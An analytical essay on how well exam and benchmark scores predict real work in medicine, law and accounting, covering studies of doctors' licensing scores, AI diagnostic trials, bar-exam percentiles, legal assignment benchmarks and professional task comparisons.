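A computer can't check whether a patient got better the way it can check a proof, run a program or confirm that a model has found a flag. The result may take weeks to become clear, and it depends on what the patient and the doctor do with the advice. Unlike the other fields, though, medicine has studies that compare doctors' licensing scores with what later happened to their patients. These studies test whether exam scores predict performance in practice, at least for human doctors.

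### Doctors' scores and their patients

American doctors must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). In 2014 John Norcini and colleagues studied foreign-trained doctors who treated heart attacks and heart failure in Pennsylvania hospitals. Patients whose doctors had scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between the 50th and 84th percentiles) had about 4% lower mortality. A later study of nearly 200,000 hospital stays under more than 1,750 family physicians and general internists also linked higher scores to lower mortality, as well as to shorter stays, according to USMLE (2023), the body that runs the exam.

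Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the records from the later study to account for many patients sharing a doctor and many doctors sharing a hospital. Of 150,907 patients, 2.7% died in hospital. A score one standard deviation higher went with 6% lower odds of death (confidence interval 1% to 11%), which is between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in mortality and differences between hospitals for 12%, so even a perfect measure of a doctor's skill would do little to predict whether a particular patient survives.

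Three of the four researchers work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which holds the exam data. The study is also observational, so high scorers may get jobs where patients do better for other reasons, although the analysis adjusted for how ill the patients were and how many patients the hospital treated. But everyone in the data had passed the exam, and this range restriction probably makes the link look weaker than it is.

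Exam scores predict other exam scores more reliably than they predict performance at work. A study of one American training programme, *Do the selection criteria of internal medicine residency program predict resident performance?*, found that scores on the second step of the licensing exam predicted doctors' results on knowledge tests throughout four years of training, but were not a good predictor of their performance as residents. However, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked low marks in two postgraduate medical exams to later professional sanctions.

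The human evidence supports a weak link between exam scores and patient care, and only for people who had also spent years on hospital wards.

### Models and the exams

Researchers usually test models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, on which about 60% is a pass. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% in December 2022, its Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% five months later, and Med-Gemini scored 91.1% in spring 2024. Scores on these licensing questions now have little room to rise. *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*, by Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues, later tested several models on 702 questions of the kind that orthopaedic surgeons face. OpenAI's o3 answered 93.6% correctly, far more than GPT-4.

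Doctors also need to recognise when they might be wrong, and the models of 2024 and early 2025 did this much worse than their scores implied. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* describes a test of four systems on 237 questions. GPT-4o got 71 wrong and rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 on 67 of them. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports the same pattern on MedQA, where every model gave its confidence as more than 80 out of 100 whether it was right or wrong. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to each answer were more useful, because they were more often high for correct answers than for wrong ones. By 2025 there were signs of improvement. Diniz and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's confidence differed from its accuracy by only about 2 percentage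 points on average.

Other tests used different kinds of questions. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used problems designed to catch out solvers who apply familiar patterns rigidly. The best models tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had low accuracy but were still overconfident. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested whether models could recognise when a patient's notes did not settle the diagnosis. For example, one set of notes fell short of the criteria for primary biliary cholangitis, a liver disease, and could also have indicated autoimmune hepatitis. Five leading models averaged 52% accuracy. A smaller model the researchers trained for the task scored between 80% and 90%, so the weakness seems to have come from what developers trained models to do, and it may well be smaller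 in newer models.

### Diagnosis by a system working alone

Dominic King, who leads health work at Microsoft AI, pointed out that patients, unlike exam questions, don't arrive with the relevant facts already chosen (reported in Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas*). He made the remark when the company published its largest diagnostic study in *Science* on 22 October 2026.

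The study turned written cases into step-by-step investigations. The doctor or AI system being evaluated sees a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only when asked for it. The researchers record whether the final diagnosis was correct and what the visits and tests would have cost. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents with different roles, such as asking questions, ordering tests and disputing the other agents' conclusions.

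*Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives the results of a study that used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of patients admitted to hospital from an emergency department.

| | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| Hard journal cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| Emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% |

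The "4 times" in that headline compares the system with doctors who had no reference materials and scored 22% on the hard cases. With references, the ratio falls to 2.3, and on the emergency cases it is 1.7. The doctors were also generalists working alone on journal cases that would normally go to specialists or whole teams, and the study included no specialists, as Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* notes.

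Most of the ability comes from the underlying model. Punto Informatico reports that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, solved 78.9% of the hard cases, at a cost of about $8,400 each. MAI-DxO added about four points and saved about $3,000 a case. It helped weaker models much more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%. It made almost no difference on the emergency cases, where GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. Microsoft attributes this to gains shrinking as a system approaches the highest possible score.

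That ceiling may be well below 100%. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 of them. If the unreviewed records contain mistakes at a similar rate, a system that was always right would still be marked wrong on many of them. The journal cases were published, so they may have been in the training data, but the similar score on hospital records suggests that this is not the main explanation.

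Libnanews lists other limits. The emergency records cover only patients with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis, and leave out those who went straight to intensive care. When the file doesn't answer a question, the gatekeeper may make up a plausible answer. The study also did not measure whether the treatment would have been safe or what happened to the patients afterwards.

Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used the records of real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers there and at Harvard gave o1, a 2024 model from OpenAI, only the information in the record at each stage of the visit. At the first stage, when a nurse decides how urgent a case is, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026)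 quotes Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, who was impressed that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". Rodman doubted that it would have done as well with the record of a patient who had spent a month in hospital. The model worked from text alone, without seeing or hearing the patients.

So far, the exam scores of 2022 and 2023 look like a good forecast. The successors of models that could answer licensing questions diagnose written cases better than generalist doctors do. In both studies, however, the facts came from the record, and nobody had to act on the answer.

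### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a person does both of those jobs. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and asked them to imagine being the patient, choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each participant to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600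 answers.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a response and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%.

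The transcripts show two places where information got lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time, down from 95%, largely because users left out details. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user added more later. The rest of the drop, from 69% to about a third, came after the model had made a correct suggestion. Models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Of the three models, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions.

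The models were partly at fault. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

#### Did exam scores or simulated patients predict the result?

Bean and colleagues then checked whether simpler tests would have revealed the problem. They scored each model on the 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios, with a separate score for each scenario. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

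They also ran 300 simulated conversations in which language models played the patients in place of the human participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. Their choices of response also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did. To test whether the same scenarios were hard for both groups, the researchers fitted a line relating real people's scores to simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people also scored ten points higher on average. A slope of 0 would mean no relation. For the choice of response, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01.

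This result is strong evidence on the level question, because models that passed the relevant exam questions could not necessarily advise patients as well as a person with the same score might. It is weak evidence on the ranking question, because the comparison covered only three models of similar age and concerned which scenarios would go badly, not which model would serve people best.

It also bears on Microsoft's study, where the gatekeeper is a kind of simulated patient that answers whatever the system asks. An 80% score there could therefore greatly overstate how well the system would do with real patients. Microsoft plans to test this in a study at Beth Israel Deaconess, in which patients will talk to the system directly.

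The three chatbots date from 2024 and are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance, but say it is unclear whether better exam scores will improve results with real users. In 2026 Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a newer product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health for the public, on cases that doctors had judged to be emergencies. In 52% of them it recommended less urgent care, for instance telling patients whose breathing was failing to see a doctor within a day or two. Judging urgency was also the weaker skill of the 2024 models when they worked alone.

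### A system that interviews the patient

Doctors learn to ask about symptoms that patients leave out. Google's AMIE, a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, does this too. It interviews patients in writing, keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and chooses its next question to get missing information. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026) tested AMIE between April and November 2025 on patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment, and the doctor or nurse practitioner received the transcript and a summary.

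Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis. AMIE's list, which could have up to seven entries, included it in 90% of cases. It was in the top three in 75% of cases and first in 56%, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*, which describes the version published in October 2026 with 98 patients. Evaluators who did not know whether a clinician or AMIE had written each plan rated the two about equally for diagnosis, appropriateness and safety, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. This gap is partly because AMIE had neither the patient's full medical record nor a physical examination to work from.

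A physician watched every conversation with AMIE, Google's chatbot, and never had to stop one. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the supervisors recorded one invented fact and clarified medical points in five cases. In another case, a clinician worried that AMIE had caused anxiety by listing lymphoma as a possibility.

AMIE seems to have got much more information from its patients than the chatbots in Bean's study did, though AMIE's patients had real symptoms to report and an upcoming doctor's appointment. The AMIE study had no control group, and it excluded pregnant women, people with psychiatric complaints and anyone who could not use a computer in English. It does not show whether patients who talked to AMIE recovered sooner or got better care.

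### Clinicians with an assistant

Early experiments suggest that experts struggle to use a model's advice well, though they should be better at it than the public. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model did only marginally better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. They cite a similar result for radiologists reading chest X-rays.

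The best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics around Nairobi, Kenya, which built GPT-4o into its medical records software. The model automatically reads what the clinician has typed and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of training and often no senior doctor to consult.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of physicians examined 1,469 records from an early version of this system, used between July and September 2024. The guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The panel judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 cases, the advice fully removed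 a risk in the clinician's original notes.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a later version in 16 of the clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant, and 9,691 patients took part between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and events such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. The two groups of clinicians were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjusting for this the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show an effect.

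The assistant did improve the care recorded in clinicians' notes. An expert panel was more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71) in the notes of clinicians who had the assistant. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents a patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that the system had marked red to flag a critical problem. It rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice in full only 19.5% of the time and ignored it 23.2% of the time. The panel thought the clinician's decision to follow or depart from the advice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Because the software read the notes automatically, it avoided some of the trouble that members of the public had in explaining their symptoms to a chatbot, but it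 did not solve the other problem of getting people to act on good advice and reject bad advice.

GPT-4o was already an old model when the trial ran, and current models would probably give better advice. That could improve at most the 8% of red alerts that were not clearly sound, whereas clinicians did not fully follow four fifths of all red alerts. A model's exam score does not predict how often clinicians follow its advice, which depends on the clinicians, their workload and how the software presents the advice. Removing the clinician from the decision would avoid this problem, but it would also remove the person who catches harmful recommendations. Utah is moving in this direction by loosening supervision in stages for an AI that prescribes acne treatments.

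Agweyu and colleagues designed the Kenyan trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They note that detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths might take more than 100,000 patients. Abulela and colleagues studied 150,907 patients and found that a better licensing score in doctors was associated with 6% lower odds of death. If a better AI model improved patients' results by a similar amount, a trial the size of the Kenyan one would almost certainly fail to detect the improvement.

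## Law: from the bar exam to whole legal assignments

Researchers can't count a lawyer's successes the way hospitals count deaths, because the result of a case or deal depends heavily on the facts and the other side. To study whether the bar exam predicts good lawyering, they have mostly asked the people who work with lawyers.

### Bar scores and working lawyers

*Putting the Bar to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2024) compared lawyers' results on their first attempt at the Nevada bar exam with ratings of their skills. The researchers contacted all 1,414 lawyers who had taken the exam between 2014 and February 2020 and then joined the state's bar, and 524 took part. Each named two supervisors, two colleagues and a judge, who rated the lawyer from 1 to 5 on 26 skills, such as identifying the relevant facts of a case and writing persuasively. The lawyers also rated themselves. The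 comparison was adjusted for age, gender, race and time since the exam.

| Who gave the rating | Gain if the lawyer passed first time | Gain for a score one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer | 1% | 1% |
| Colleagues | 1% | 0% |
| Supervisors | 5% | 2% |
| Judges | 6% | 4% |

The percentages are shares of the five-point maximum, so the 4% in the judges' ratings is 0.2 points. Two of the researchers wrote in Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023) that the link between the multiple-choice section and the ratings was "negligible, although positive", and concluded that the state had been wrong to rely on the exam alone.

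This is somewhat harsh. Almost all the ratings fell between 3 and 5, so 0.2 points is a tenth of the range that raters used. Bar scores alone explained up to 12% of the variation in ratings, depending on who did the rating, which means a correlation of up to about 0.35. That is no worse than Sackett's figures for the tests employers use in hiring, even though those figures include corrections that raise them.

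The exam's performance test, two 90-minute tasks that imitate legal work, explained at most 3% of the variation, while the 200 multiple-choice questions explained up to 10%. The performance test is more realistic, but luck probably affects its scores more because two tasks are a small sample.

The study has other weaknesses. Lawyers chose their own raters, and the different groups of raters agreed only modestly with one another. Every lawyer in it had eventually passed the bar exam, which again restricts the range of scores, though the 84 who failed at first widen it a little. About half of those 84 received ratings at or above the average. One of the researchers, the law school dean David Faigman, had campaigned against California's high pass mark since 2017 (UC Law SF, 2025).

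The link between bar exam scores and legal ability may be closer when researchers test lawyers' skills directly. Klein (1983), in *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills*, gave 485 bar applicants a two-day test of basic oral and written legal tasks and found that it measured skills similar but not identical to those measured by the bar exam.

Good lawyers can also do badly on the exam. Scott and colleagues cite an experiment in which 16 practising attorneys, all on a list of "super lawyers", took a simulated multiple-choice section. None would have passed, and those who had practised longest got the fewest questions right. The sample was small and the attorneys had no reason to study or try hard, but the result suggests that experienced lawyers forget much of what the exam asks and work well without it. A model with a near-perfect score therefore has useful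 knowledge that many experts lack, but their expertise doesn't depend on that knowledge.

*Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering* (Weatherford, 2025) describes a new route to a licence that Nevada's Supreme Court approved in May 2025. Applicants will take a 100-question multiple-choice exam and a one-day performance test, and do 40 to 60 hours of supervised work with clients. The supervised work lets the state observe some legal practice before it grants a licence. The case for the performance test is weaker, since scores on the old performance test had little relation to lawyers' ratings. Most of the country is changing more slowly. In July 2026, 44 US jurisdictions still gave the older bar exam and 10 gave its replacement, according to NCBE (2026), which writes both exams.

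### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

In March 2023, OpenAI said GPT-4's bar exam score was in the top 10% of test-takers. GPT-4 scored about 298 out of 400, well above the pass mark of 260 to 270 in most states. The top-10% claim is much weaker. The bar examiners publish no percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where its figure came from. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced it to a chart for a February sitting of the Illinois exam. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, so they score much lower than other candidates.

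Martínez then worked out where the same score would fall in other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| July candidates taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the average for first-time candidates (287.6) from official data, and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. On this curve, 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4, and about 30% score below a pass mark of 270. GPT-4 therefore scores higher than about 32 of every 70 who pass, or 46%. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* gives this figure as the 48th percentile in its abstract and the 45th in its results.

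GPT-4's 15th-percentile rank for writing is probably a little too low. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored under 135 on the written part, but candidates pass on their total score, so some pass with weak essays because they did well on multiple choice. Including them would raise GPT-4's rank, though it would stay well below the middle. Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice section and got the same score as OpenAI, but questioned how the essays were graded.

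GPT-4 passed the bar exam and scored about average among people who had just qualified. It did best on the multiple-choice questions, which are the part of the exam least like a lawyer's work.

### What bar questions give away

Unlike clients, bar questions usually indicate which legal issue is involved. *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam* (Barros, Moore and Barros-King) tested how much this hint helped GPT-4 by also giving it a law school exam that states only the facts. In one question, Beth sells land to Carl under a deed that reserves a right of way for a neighbour, Abe. Most American states do not let a seller reserve such a right for a third person.

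In August 2024, Barros and colleagues tested GPT-4 on bar and law school questions. It did fairly well on the bar questions they tried and poorly on the law school ones. In a problem about a right of way, GPT-4 listed general points and missed the relevant rule. Asked directly whether the right of way was valid, it answered that it appeared to be. When the question named the rule, GPT-4 explained it well but then applied an exception that did not fit and reached the wrong conclusion. In preliminary tests a year later, GPT-5 was much better at finding the issue on its own.

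Law school exams now leave little room for improvement too. At the University of Maryland, professors graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students in 2025 and gave it marks from A+ to B. A year later the much newer GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*

General models still make mistakes on bar exam questions. *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports a test by Descrybe, which sells a competing legal product. ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 multiple-choice questions, while Descrybe's system missed none. Of the 52 wrong answers, 49 gave no sign of doubt. The questions came from a published practice exam, so they may have been in any of the systems' training data.

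LegalBench, a collection of short legal reasoning tasks, is close to saturation. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard of October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.6%, and the top 38 models were within 4.5 points of one another. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 86.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, several versions later, scored 87.0%.

Small differences in LegalBench scores are a poor guide to how well models do legal research. *Legal Research Bench* tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions written by practising attorneys. The models could search the web and case law, and an answer counted only if it met every criterion and its citations checked out. Seven of these models are also among the top 38 on LegalBench, and their scores on the two tests correlate at only about 0.35. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked fourth on LegalBench but fully answered only 20.8% of the research questions,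 while GPT-5.5 ranked twelfth and fully answered 40.0%.

When the same models answered the research questions without tools, their scores correlated with LegalBench at about 0.85. LegalBench therefore seems to measure what a model can do from memory, which is a small part of research. Without tools, the best model's score fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. This evidence is thin, however, because it covers only seven models, whose LegalBench scores span three points. The sample also leaves out the best model at research, Claude Opus 4.8, which is not in LegalBench's top 38.

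Percipient (2026), a legal services company that sells AI evaluation, found a similar pattern when experienced attorneys graded models' work blind. Nine of ten model variants scored within eight points of each other on document review, but scores on insurance coverage analysis differed by up to 37 points. A buyer who tested only document review would have had little reason to prefer one model over another.

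### Whole assignments

Harvey built its benchmark from the kind of work a law firm gives a junior lawyer. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes an assignment about the purchase of a fictional software company for $458 million. The model gets a short instruction from a partner and a folder of documents, including eight important contracts and others that may be irrelevant. The model has to find the clauses that take effect when the company changes owner, judge the risk each poses to the deal, and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

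The rubric for this memo has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. Some are simple, such as noticing that an exclusive licence stops being exclusive after the sale. Others require the model to add up the client's financial exposure or reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently. Grupen and colleagues justify all-pass scoring by arguing that a report which finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either missed risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes.

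LAB-AA, the version run by Artificial Analysis, uses 120 unpublished assignments, five from each of 24 areas of law. Three language models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division, check every criterion separately. An assignment's score is the share of the three models that mark every criterion as met. A serious fabrication (a "material hallucination") reduces the score to zero.

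Astra for Law, which adds a legal search index and legal research instructions to GPT-6.2 Astra, led in November 2026. It scored 20.8%, equivalent to 25 of the 120 assignments, and met 94.4% of the individual criteria. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria but scored only 8.9%. It averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per assignment, compared with 0.03 for Astra for Law.

OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* also reports results on Harvey's own version of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, completed 4.6% of assignments. Two months later, under the same conditions, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 14.6% and the legal configuration completed 16.2%. On *Legal Research Bench*, Astra for Law fully answered 112 of 208 questions (53.8%), up from about 46% in September.

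### The arithmetic of all-pass scoring

If a rubric has n criteria and a model meets each with probability p, independently of the rest, it meets them all with probability pⁿ. With 30 criteria and a 95% chance of meeting each, the probability of meeting them all is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. With a 99% chance on each, it is about 74%.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | 9 criteria | 30 criteria | 57 criteria |
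|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 63% | 21% | 5% |
| 97% | 76% | 40% | 18% |
| 99% | 91% | 74% | 56% |

Harvey's public assignments have about 60 criteria each, but because missed criteria cluster, the actual scores are close to what about 30 independent criteria would give. Astra for Law met 94.4% of criteria and scored 20.8%, equivalent to 27 independent criteria. In the separate run by Vals AI, GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of criteria and passed 16.3% of assignments, equivalent to 33, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% and passed 27.1%, equivalent to 35.

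Part of the gap between exam and assignment scores comes from the scoring rule. Descrybe's three general models got between 88.5% and 93.5% of the bar questions right. If examiners marked those questions in blocks of 30 and gave credit only for a perfect block, the models would score roughly 3% to 13%. The best model in Harvey's first results, two months later, completed 7.1% of its assignments. The match is partly a coincidence, because bar questions and rubric criteria differ in difficulty. Still, it shows that a low all-pass score does not by itself mean that a model is worse at assignments than at exams.

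Small gains in the share of criteria met can also raise the overall score sharply. GPT-6 Astra met 90.6% of LAB-AA's criteria and scored 8.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8%, missing about a third fewer, and scored 15.0%. If an assignment is equivalent to 30 independent criteria, a model that met 97% would complete about 40% of the assignments, provided it avoided hallucinations. Forecasts based only on the headline score are therefore likely to underestimate how fast it rises.

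The scoring rule is only part of the explanation. In *Legal Research Bench*, about 41% of failures missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, such as the main legal conclusion. Many of the rest lacked a required statute or precedent. In 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but cited a source that was invalid or did not contain what the answer claimed. The last few criteria may also be the hardest, in which case moving from 94% to 99% would take much longer than moving from 90% to 94%.

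### Would a lawyer pass?

Neither Artificial Analysis nor Vals AI lists a lawyer's score on these assignments, so it is unclear whether 20.8% is far below a good junior lawyer's score or close to it.

Lawyers would score below 100%, partly because graders disagree. When three attorneys graded the same answers for *Legal Research Bench*, they agreed on only 83.4% of the criteria. Under an all-pass rule, a judge who wrongly failed 2% of the criteria would pass a flawless answer to an assignment with 30 criteria only 55% of the time if the mistakes were independent. In practice the mistakes cluster, and the attorneys agreed on 87.9% of whole answers. The rubrics can be wrong too. Vals AI notes that Harvey removed 17 criteria from its 120 unpublished assignments because no answer could meet them. METR found a similar limit in software, where maintainers accepted only 68% of changes that their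 own projects had already merged.

Human baselines do exist for shorter legal tasks. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reported that in early 2025 Vals AI compared five legal AI products with a control group of independent lawyers on seven tasks. On questions about documents, Harvey's product scored 94.8% and the lawyers 70.1%, according to New Market Pitch's *Is Harvey better than a lawyer today?* Someone who met each of 30 independent criteria 70% of the time would meet all 30 on only about two assignments in 100,000. Law firms obviously do better than that, because their lawyers know the client, have more time, and check one another's work.

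Law firms check work before it reaches the client, which makes it difficult to compare models with lawyers fairly. A partner who finds a missing risk in a junior lawyer's memo sends it back, and the client sees only the corrected version. All-pass grading holds a model's first draft to the standard of that corrected version. For ranking a model against a junior lawyer, it would be fairer to use the lawyer's first draft. A client deciding whether to use a model without any review should instead compare it with the firm's finished work. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which had experts judge the same legal work both by rubric and by direct comparison, notes that the field has no settled standard for choosing between such methods.

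## Accounting, office and freelance work: from short tasks to whole projects

The legal benchmark has no human scores for comparison. Accounting has some, for shorter tasks, and the models easily outscored the humans. Researchers have also compared models with professionals on office documents and freelance projects, and the results depend heavily on how much of the job the test includes.

### Accountants and models on the same tasks

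American accountants must pass a four-part exam to become certified public accountants (CPAs). In 2023, Marc Eulerich and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pass this exam and three other accounting exams, averaging about 85%, once they gave it worked examples and tools such as a calculator.

Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce tests and training data for AI developers, later gave licensed accountants and AI models the same four simplified month-end closes (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). A month-end close is the routine in which accountants settle a company's books for the month. The 12 CPAs Mercor hired had an average of five and a half years' experience. Each close required searching the company's files for the right numbers, doing the calculations and delivering a table of results.

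The accountants scored about 37% on average, with a range from 0% to about 90%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. Meeting one grading criterion cost $0.21 with the model and $10.35 with an accountant on the median American wage.

Older models did far worse on these tasks. GPT-4o, released a year after GPT-4, scored close to zero. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69% that summer. Passing the exam in 2023 was therefore a sign of what later models would do. But a model from about that time could do almost none of this work, while people who had passed the same exam got more than a third of it right.

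The 37% is a poor measure of how accountants perform in their own jobs. The participants had no colleagues to ask and did not know the company. Mercor's experts had originally written the tasks to make AI models fail, so they included requirements that were easy to miss and that built on one another. A single overlooked number could ruin a score. The task writers had predicted 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one. One writer said that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

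Barton also points out that the tasks happened to test what models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and left out client communication and knowing which questions to ask. Mercor sells this kind of test and data and benefits from the attention, though Barton says the company considered not publishing the results because it feared people would misread them.

#### A year of books and a client's tax file

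Each month-end close in Mercor's study starts from correct records, whereas an accountant in a real job starts from last month's close, including any mistakes in it. In 2025 Penrose, an accounting software start-up, tested how models handle this with AccountingBench, in which they kept a real company's books month after month. The best models closed the first months almost correctly, but small errors carried forward, and by the end of the year the books were badly wrong. Current models are several generations newer and would presumably stay accurate for longer, but the experiment shows why a perfect score on separate closes is weak evidence that a model can keep a company's books for a whole year.

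Current models still struggle with tax assignments that involve many files. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* has 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files in total, or about 36 per assignment. The agent has to investigate the client's records and find issues the client may have overlooked, and it passes if it meets at least 95% of the rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of its attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer version of the model that scored 100% in Mercor's study, passes 9.2%.

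The Mercor study has a human baseline, but the tax leaderboard ranks only models, so nobody knows whether accountants working alone under the same rule would pass 10% of the tax assignments or 60%. The two results therefore don't show that models are expert at closing books and hopeless at tax.

### GDPval

OpenAI designed GDPval, released in September 2025, to cover many kinds of professional work. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) describes its 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals built each task from real work. The model gets a prompt and reference files and has to produce a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or similar product. According to the Marketing AI Institute, experts then compare the model's product with the professional's version without knowing which is which.

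The best model at launch was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Experts rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. A model equal to the professionals would score a little over 50%, because the score includes ties. If experts called 10% of comparisons ties, for example, it would win half of the other 90% and score 55%. Opus 4.1 was therefore a little worse than the professionals on average.

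OpenAI also estimated that models did the tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than the experts. The estimate covers only the model's running time and fees, not the time people would spend checking and correcting the work.

GDPval's main weakness is that everything the model needs comes with the prompt, as Under30CEO reports in an account of a rival benchmark. Hua and colleagues explain why this matters with the example of a grant review. Drafting a review from a prepared file is different work from having to find the relevant documents in an archive, because with a prepared file someone else has already decided what counts as evidence. They also note that GDPval's grant task leaves out the sign-off and filing that complete the job in an office. These omissions limit what the score measures but do not make it wrong.

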